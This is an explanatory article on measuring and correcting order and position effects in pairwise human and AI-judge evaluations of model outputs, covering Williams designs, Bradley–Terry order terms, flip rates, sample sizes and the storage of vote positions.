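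This matters if raters judge an answer by contrast with the one before it. Suppose A is excellent, B, C and D are equally good, and any answer shown right after A loses 0.4 points. With cyclic rotation, B's average falls by 0.3 points while C's and D's stay the same, so B may look like the worst of the three. With the Williams design, all three lose 0.1 points, so the comparison between them is fair. A's lead is still 0.1 points too large, and no choice of orders can fix that, because A never follows itself.

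The Williams design also handles pattern ranking better than cyclic rotation does. Under cyclic rotation, raters who write 1-2-3-4 down the page rank A above B three times out of four, and do the same for B above C, C above D and D above A. These false preferences form a circle, so they cancel out in an overall ranking, but they distort the results for individual pairs. If A and B are equally good and 30 percent of raters follow the pattern, A will beat B 57.5 percent of the time. In the Williams design above, each output comes before each other output in two of the four orders, so pattern rankings split evenly for every pair.

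An even number of outputs needs only as many orders as there are outputs. An odd number needs twice as many, so five answers, as in the MIT study, would take ten orders. Since raters usually see different outputs for every prompt, the letters should stand for models. Researchers should randomly assign letters to models and orders to raters, and use each order equally often.

A website that draws a new random order for every ranking gets the same balance on average. With four outputs, B comes directly after A in a quarter of all possible orders, just as in the Williams design. After thousands of rankings, the two methods will hardly differ. The Williams design is more useful in a small study, such as one with 12 experts, where random draws could put B directly after A six times and C directly after A only once.

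Both methods balance only the order on the screen, and raters can read five outputs in more orders than two. If reading order matters, the site can reveal the outputs one at a time, although raters who can scroll back may still compare them in any order.

### Does scoring one output at a time avoid the problem?

Showing raters one output at a time prevents bias toward one side of the screen, but scores can still depend on when an output appears in the session. If raters grow stricter over an hour and one model's answers always come late, that model's average score will be too low. Randomizing the order spreads the effect of increasing strictness evenly across the models.

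Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) studied other drawbacks of single scores in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. Professional translators marked errors in one machine translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or said which of two was better. The same three people judged each translation in all three formats.

When two translations contained the same error, the translators often marked it in one and missed it in the other. For Chinese to English, they marked shared errors consistently 27 percent of the time when they saw the translations separately and 68 percent when they saw them together. For English to German, the figures were 45 and 79 percent. Inconsistent marking can give two equally good translations different scores. Ties were therefore less common when translators read the translations separately (about 7 percent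 of pairs) than when they marked errors side by side (12 to 17 percent).

The translators also agreed with one another more in the side-by-side formats. Chance-corrected agreement for English to German rose from 0.23 with single translations to 0.36 with side-by-side marking. For Chinese to English, it rose only from 0.22 to 0.25. Some of this increase could come from position, because if the three translators saw a pair in the same arrangement and shared a preference for one side, they would agree more often.

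The formats also differ in timing, because Song and colleagues collected the single-translation data in 2023, for another purpose, and the rest in 2024. The translators may have improved in between, or remembered some of the texts. Consistency rose by nearly 20 percentage points even for translations that never appeared side by side, perhaps because comparing translations sharpened the translators' standards or because they had another year of practice.

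Dsouza and Kovatchev found no such advantage for comparisons when students judged the same AI answers in both formats. Two students chose the same winner, or both had no preference, in 59 percent of direct comparisons and 54 percent of cases where the researchers worked out the winner from separate scores. With the same correction for chance, agreement was 0.40 for direct comparisons and 0.38 for separate scores. The students rated general quality instead of marking specific errors, which may be why seeing the answers together helped them less.

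The same person's comparisons and separate scores don't always favor the same output. The students' comparisons matched their separate scores only 60 percent of the time, though most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format. Separate scores therefore don't reliably show whether position changed a particular vote.

The format mattered less for the overall ranking of systems. Song and colleagues compared five pairs of translation systems in each of two language directions. In nine of the ten pairs, the same system came out ahead in all three formats. In the remaining pair, the other system came out ahead when people simply chose the better translation, but by a margin that chance could explain. Choosing the better translation also took about 60 percent less time per output than marking errors in one translation at a time.

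There is little direct evidence on contrast between successive AI outputs. The annotator of Estonian texts mentioned earlier noticed it, but Chatbot Arena's voters, who judged a new prompt each time, did not become harsher toward a pair after seeing a strong one. Contrast may be stronger when a rater scores several answers to the same prompt in a row, as in the MIT study, because the previous answer is an obvious standard for the next. If the order is random, researchers could measure this by checking whether an answer's score depends on which model wrote the previous answer.

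Researchers could also prevent this kind of contrast by giving each rater only one answer per prompt, but differences in raters' strictness would then add noise. Suppose raters' average strictness varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and their individual scores vary by another 1.5 points. Comparing two answers scored by different people would then take about 44 percent more scores than comparing two answers scored by the same person with equal precision. A compromise that requires fewer scores is to have the same person score both answers with several other prompts in between, so that the rater is less likely to have the earlier answer in mind.

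## Can the effect be measured and corrected after the votes are in?

Analysts can measure and correct the effect after voting only if the data show which answer appeared on which side and the models switched sides often enough. They can then add a term to the Bradley–Terry model that estimates the advantage of a side and removes it from the ratings. This doesn't work if the same model always had the better position. The term also removes only an advantage that all models and raters share.

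### The home-advantage model

Sports teams tend to win more often at home, so a fair rating has to separate a team's strength from the advantage of its own ground. Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver published a standard solution in 1977. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain that it also suits taste tests, where people may prefer a sample because they tried it first. The solution is to add an order term, *b*, to the difference in strengths:

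$$P(i \text{ beats } j \mid i \text{ on the left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j + b)}}$$

A positive *b* means the left side has an advantage, and a negative *b* means the right side does. Fitting the model estimates the strengths and *b* together. At the best fit, the predicted number of wins equals the actual number, both for the left side and for each AI model.

The calculation is simple with two models. In the earlier example, A won 66.8 percent of the time on the left and 52.5 percent on the right, which correspond to log odds of 0.7 and 0.1. Their average, 0.4, is A's lead in quality. Half their difference, 0.3, is the advantage of the left side. Neither figure depends on how often A appeared on the left, so the lead is correct even if A did so 70 percent of the time.

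The order term also reverses the shrinkage that remains when each model appears equally often on each side. With a left-side advantage of 2, balanced data made A's lead look like 0.17, and the order term restores it to 0.4. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for correcting AI judges, therefore estimates the order term directly instead of averaging the two orders. The paper shows that averaged win rates generally don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, whatever strengths the models have.

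Published order terms are not always on the same scale. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) uses a coefficient twice as large as *b*, because that coefficient compares playing first with playing second instead of with a neutral position.

### One more column in Chatbot Arena's regression

Chatbot Arena's ratings come from a regression that could easily include an order term. LMSYS, which then ran the site, describes the setup in *Does style matter?* Each vote is a row of numbers, with 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. The outcome is 1 if the left model wins and 0 if it loses.

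The regression has no constant, so it predicts that the left answer wins exactly half the time when two models are equally strong. Adding a constant would estimate the left side's advantage. A constant of 0.08, for example, would mean that the left answer wins 52 percent of votes between equal models. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) describes such a constant as the typical way to model an order effect. Standard software can also estimate this kind of effect. An example in R-universe's *Package 'BradleyTerry2'* rates baseball teams first without home advantage and then with it.

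The constant measures the left side's advantage only if each row of data lists the two models in their left-to-right order on screen. Chiang and colleagues describe the ratings with each pair of models in numerical order and the outcome showing whether the higher-numbered model won. A constant there would measure an advantage for higher-numbered models, which is unrelated to screen position. If analysts enter every vote twice, once with each model listed first, the constant is always zero.

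LMSYS already adds terms to the regression for the length and formatting of answers. These terms moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th place to 10th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th. An order term would usually change the ranking much less. Random assignment puts every model on each side of the screen about equally often, so order effects mostly cancel, whereas a model that writes long answers does so on either side.

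The order term would also be easier to interpret than a length term. Longer answers may win because they are better, as LMSYS acknowledges, so correcting for length can remove credit for real quality. If sides are assigned at random, the better answer is equally likely to appear on either side, so correcting for order would not have this problem.

### When position and model can't be separated

An order term can't help if a company always shows its new model on the left and its old one on the right. A difference in quality between the models and a preference for one side would explain the votes equally well, and collecting more votes in the same arrangement would not separate the two.

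Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If a site compares new models only with old ones and always puts the new one on the left, an advantage for the left looks the same as an advantage for new models.

Cai and colleagues give the exact condition for separating the left-side advantage from differences in model strength. Comparisons must link all the models, directly or through other models, and there must be a loop of comparisons in which the left-side advantages don't cancel out. The simplest loop is one pair shown in both orders. Such a loop can also exist when each pair appears in only one order. Suppose A is always to the left of B, B to the left of C, and C to the left of A, and the left model wins 55 percent of the time in each pair. A can't be stronger than B, B stronger than C and C stronger than A, so in the statistical model the extra wins count as an effect of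 being on the left.

That conclusion assumes that each model has a single overall strength. Real preferences can be circular. For example, raters might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its tone and C to A for its brevity. This circle would appear in the regression as a position effect. Showing the same pair in both orders avoids the problem.

Even when the data meet the condition, the estimates can be imprecise. If A appears on the left in 95 percent of its comparisons with an equally good model, measuring its lead takes about five times as many votes as with an even split. With a 70–30 split, it takes about 20 percent more. In a very small study where the left answer happens to win every vote, the best-fitting estimate of the left position's advantage is infinite. Butler and Whelan provide a procedure for spotting such cases before fitting the model.

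### When the advantage isn't the same for everyone

The basic order term gives every model the same advantage from position, which may be wrong. In chess, strong players may be better at exploiting the first move. Glickman looked for this in 11,802 tournament games that had a winner, using a model that lets White's advantage vary with the average strength of the two players. The advantage may have risen slightly among the strongest players, but the evidence was inconclusive.

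AI models could also differ in how much they gain from a position. In the earlier example, A gained more from the left than B did, and ignoring position turned a true lead of 0.4 into an estimate of 0.59. Adding a shared order term gives 0.60, which is no better.

Butler and Whelan describe a more flexible version that gives each team one strength at home and another away. For AI models, these would be strengths on the left and on the right. With at least three models, each compared with the others on both sides, this version can show that one model gains more from the left than another does. Analysts must still decide whether the rating should use the left strength, the right strength or the average.

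Raters can also differ, with some favoring the first output and others the second. If these biases cancel out, a single order term for all raters will be zero, so it can't correct the results even though the biases still shrink the measured gaps between models. A separate order term for each rater could reveal the biases, but only if each rater casts enough votes.

### An order term for people and AI judges

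For *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected human votes that suit this kind of analysis. They inserted an advertisement at four different places in each of 258 chatbot answers. Annotators compared two versions at a time, with the left-right order randomized, and answered six questions, including which version they preferred overall. They could also choose a tie. The advertisement was labeled "Sponsored" in one condition but not in the other.

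The statistical model included an order term and treated ties as a third outcome. Counting a tie as half a win for each side is simpler, but it pulls the left side's share of wins toward 50 percent, which makes the order effect look smaller.

When annotators chose a winner, they picked the left version 50.8 percent of the time with the label and 50.9 percent without it. These shares correspond to position effects of 1.6 and 1.8 percentage points. Judging by how much annotators varied, each estimate has a standard error of about two points. The paper lists about 30 annotators per condition but describes recruiting only 12. If 12 is right, the standard error is three to four points. Either way, the true effect could be zero or as large as the order effect in many primary elections.

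The variation between annotators is also evidence against strong left and right habits that cancel out in the average. The percentage of the time each annotator chose left had a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points across annotators. With about 49 comparisons each and six answers per comparison, chance alone would produce a standard deviation between 3 and 7 points, depending on how closely the six answers agreed. If half the annotators had chosen left 60 percent of the time and the other half 40 percent, the standard deviation would have been at least 10 points.

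The two versions differed only in the placement and wording of a short advertisement, so many comparisons should have been close. But annotators could choose a tie, and the researchers replaced answers that failed attention checks, so less careful raters might show a larger effect.

Ai and colleagues also gave eight AI judges the same pairs in both orders. The results for two of them show why the number of changed verdicts is a poor measure of position bias:

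| AI judge, overall preference | Verdicts that changed after the swap | Share won by the first version | Approximate position effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, labeled ads | 13.1% | 49.4% | −1 point |
| GPT-5.4, unlabeled ads | 23.3% | 49.0% | −2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, labeled ads | 28.1% | 37.2% | −26 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, unlabeled ads | 32.8% | 35.3% | −29 points |

Almost all of Gemini's changes favored the second version. Some of GPT-5.4's changes favored the first version and others the second, and its order term was indistinguishable from zero in both conditions.

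### What two showings of the same pair reveal

Koo and colleagues' crowd workers, described earlier, judged each pair once in each order. For two answers side by side, the formula used there becomes:

$$\text{position effect} = P(\text{left twice}) - P(\text{right twice})$$

Pairs where the same answer wins twice don't affect the formula's result, because that answer wins once on the left and once on the right. The formula holds however much random noise the votes contain. A rater who guesses on 40 percent of pairs will choose left twice on about 10 percent of all pairs and right twice on about another 10 percent, and the two cancel out.

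The flip rate is the share of pairs where the preferred answer changes after a swap. It adds these two shares instead of subtracting one from the other, so it counts every change of mind as an effect of order, even though people often change their minds anyway.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people prefer the same answer when they judge a pair twice. Participants compared pairs of AI answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten people returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68 percent. Agreement was 74 percent when they had first called one answer much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better, although chance could explain that difference.

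If these pairs had appeared in reverse order the second time, someone might have concluded that order decided 32 percent of the verdicts. Some of the changes may have been from a preference to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. With only ten people, the usual rate of change could easily be ten points higher or lower. Still, 32 percent is within the 20 to 40 percent range for Koo and colleagues' crowd workers. The crowd workers' changes could therefore come entirely from ordinary inconsistency, though their task was different and they repeated it much sooner.

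Researchers can measure ordinary inconsistency by showing some pairs twice in the same order and others once in each order. Let *p* be the chance that *a* wins on the left and *q* the chance that it wins on the right. If a rater's two judgments are independent, the difference between the flip rates is:

$$\underbrace{p(1-q) + q(1-p)}_{\text{order reversed}} - \underbrace{\left[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\right]}_{\text{order repeated}} = (p-q)^2$$

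Subtracting the repeat rate from the flip rate gives the square of the position effect, which is much smaller than the effect itself. An effect of 20 percentage points adds only four points to the flip rate, and an effect of 10 points adds one.

The square is never negative, so opposite habits can't cancel out. If half the raters have a 20-point preference for the left and half have an equal preference for the right, the net position effect is zero, but reversing the order still adds four points to the flip rate. Detecting this increase reliably would take about 2,200 pairs with the order reversed and another 2,200 with it repeated. If all raters shared the same 20-point preference, about 65 pairs would be enough to detect it in the net measure.

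### Should the same person see both orders?

Having the same rater judge each pair in both orders removes differences in taste between people, but raters may remember their first verdict or want to look consistent. If they recognize half the pairs and repeat their earlier verdicts, the measured position effect falls by half, because they never choose the same side twice on those pairs.

Waiting before repeating a pair, or showing many other pairs in between, makes this less likely. If the first order was random, researchers can also check for it by estimating the position effect from each rater's first judgments alone. If the effect is clearly larger in those judgments than in the repeated pairs, memory is a likely reason.

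A randomly chosen half of the raters can see a pair in one order while the other half see it in the reverse order. Each rater then judges the pair only once, so memory of an earlier verdict can't influence them. Differences in taste between raters add noise, but they don't favor either side on average.

If raters change 32 percent of their verdicts regardless of order, asking each person twice takes about 36 percent fewer votes than collecting single votes from different people to reach the same precision. Where votes are cheap, that saving is hardly worth the risk that raters will remember their first verdict and hide the effect by repeating it. Repeats are more useful for measuring how consistent individual raters are.

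### What happens if we discard the inconsistent pairs?

Some researchers keep only the pairs where the same answer wins in both orders. This seems to leave the verdicts that reflect quality, but it removes many close comparisons.

In the example where A leads by 0.4 and the left has an advantage of 0.3, A wins both times in 35.1 percent of pairs and B wins both times in 15.8 percent. Discarding the rest removes almost half the data. A wins 69 percent of the remaining pairs, although it would win only 59.9 percent if order had no effect. If the two judgments are independent, A's apparent lead doubles exactly, whatever the size of the position effect:

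$$\ln \frac{P(A \text{ twice})}{P(B \text{ twice})} = (d + b) + (d - b) = 2d$$

The true lead is 69 Elo points, but the filtered data give 139. Filtering would double the lead even if order had no effect, because it counts a win only when the same model wins twice in a row.

The discarded pairs can differ from the rest in other ways. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested GPT-5.2 as a judge on 291 pairs where people had a clear preference. It gave the same verdict in both orders for 226 of them. It was 58.1 percent accurate on all the pairs, using both orders, and 60.2 percent accurate on the consistent ones. But the reported percentages imply that people preferred the answer without personal information in about 66 percent of the discarded pairs, compared with 52 percent of the remaining ones. The filter therefore removed unstable verdicts but also changed the mix of human preferences in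 the test.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* examined 27 sets of AI verdicts on whether a person's or a model's description was better. Removing the verdicts that depended on presentation order changed the model's share of wins by an average of 14.5 percentage points and by as much as 42.4. The paper recommends keeping those verdicts, recording the position in every trial, and accounting for it statistically.

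### How many votes does it take?

If chance decides the sides, the simplest test for a position effect is to check whether the left wins half the votes that have a winner. Let δ be the distance between the left's true share and 50 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers need about this many votes:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{1.96}{\delta^2}$$

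The 1.96 on the left comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The 1.96 on the right is 2.8 squared times 0.25, and it matches the one on the left only by coincidence. As before, the position effect is twice δ.

| Left's share of votes with a winner | Position effect | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 1 point | About 78,000 |
| 51% | 2 points | About 20,000 |
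| 52% | 4 points | About 4,900 |
| 53.3% | 6.6 points | About 1,800 |
| 55% | 10 points | About 800 |
| 60% | 20 points | About 200 |

Most studies of human raters are too small to detect effects like those in statewide primaries. Ai and colleagues had 1,548 comparisons in each condition. The smallest position effect they could have reliably detected on any one question was about seven points, or slightly more with ties excluded. Chatbot Arena has far more data, and a million votes with a winner would be enough to detect an effect of about 0.3 points.

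The table counts only votes for a winner. If 30 to 40 percent of votes are ties, as in the arenas mentioned earlier, detecting a 52 percent share takes 7,000 to 8,200 votes in total. More are needed if each person votes many times, because some people may habitually favor one side. With 49 votes per rater, even a correlation of 0.01 between votes by the same rater raises the requirement from 4,900 votes for a winner to about 7,300. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) describes models that allow for this dependence and can also use graded verdicts, such as "slightly better" and "much better".

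Order may have affected the votes even if the result isn't statistically significant. The 95 percent margin of error on the position effect is about six points with 1,000 votes and about two points with 10,000.

### Why "chosen" and "rejected" aren't enough

Many datasets for training reward models store each comparison as two texts, "chosen" and "rejected". These columns record which answer won but not where it appeared, and shuffling them after the vote can't recover the original order. A developer therefore can't estimate the order term from these datasets.

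The format can also cause errors when people use the data to test an AI judge. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) corrects one such error in his earlier work. He had trained a small evaluator on HH-RLHF, a dataset in this format, to predict which of two replies a person preferred. He randomized the order of the replies during training but always put the preferred one first during testing.

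The evaluator appeared to be right 95.2 percent of the time. When Kirin repeated the test on all 8,552 pairs, the evaluator scored 94.9 percent with the preferred reply first but only 19.2 percent with it second. In 75.8 percent of pairs, it favored the first reply in both orders. The gap between the two accuracies is 75.7 points, so by the formula above, it favored the second reply in both orders in only about 0.1 percent of pairs. Nearly all of the evaluator's changes of verdict therefore came from a preference for one position, unlike GPT-5.4's.

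Kirin then separated the part of each score that depended on the replies from the part that depended on their order. If *s*(*c*, *r*) is the score with the preferred reply first and *s*(*r*, *c*) the score with it second, and a positive score favors whichever reply is first, then:

$$\text{content} = \frac{s(c,r) - s(r,c)}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{order} = \frac{s(c,r) + s(r,c)}{2}$$

Based on the content part alone, the evaluator was right 64.7 percent of the time. A test with one random order per pair would have given only 57.1 percent, because the order part would still have determined many verdicts.

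The error also gave a false picture of how the evaluator learned. Its accuracy seemed to peak at 95.2 percent after the second round of training and fall to 62.4 percent by the fifth, which Kirin had attributed to the training schedule. In fact, the accuracy of the content part rose slightly, from 63.7 to 65.3 percent, while the preference for the first reply grew and then disappeared. An earlier check on 100 pairs missed the problem because it tested only whether the scores moved in opposite directions after a swap, which they still do when the first reply gets a constant bonus.

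Kirin could fix the test by running the evaluator again in both orders, which nobody can do with the original human votes. New raters could judge the same pairs, but this would measure the position effect for those people and that interface, not for the votes already in the dataset.

The information needed to measure the effect takes little space to store. Each vote's record should show which output was on the left, which was on the right, and which won or whether they tied. With an anonymous rater code, the time of the vote and a note on how the site chose the order, analysts can also check for individual habits, fatigue and mistakes in the randomization. If one answer can finish loading before the other, the record should include the loading times. Developers who need "chosen" and "rejected" columns can add them without deleting the original positions.
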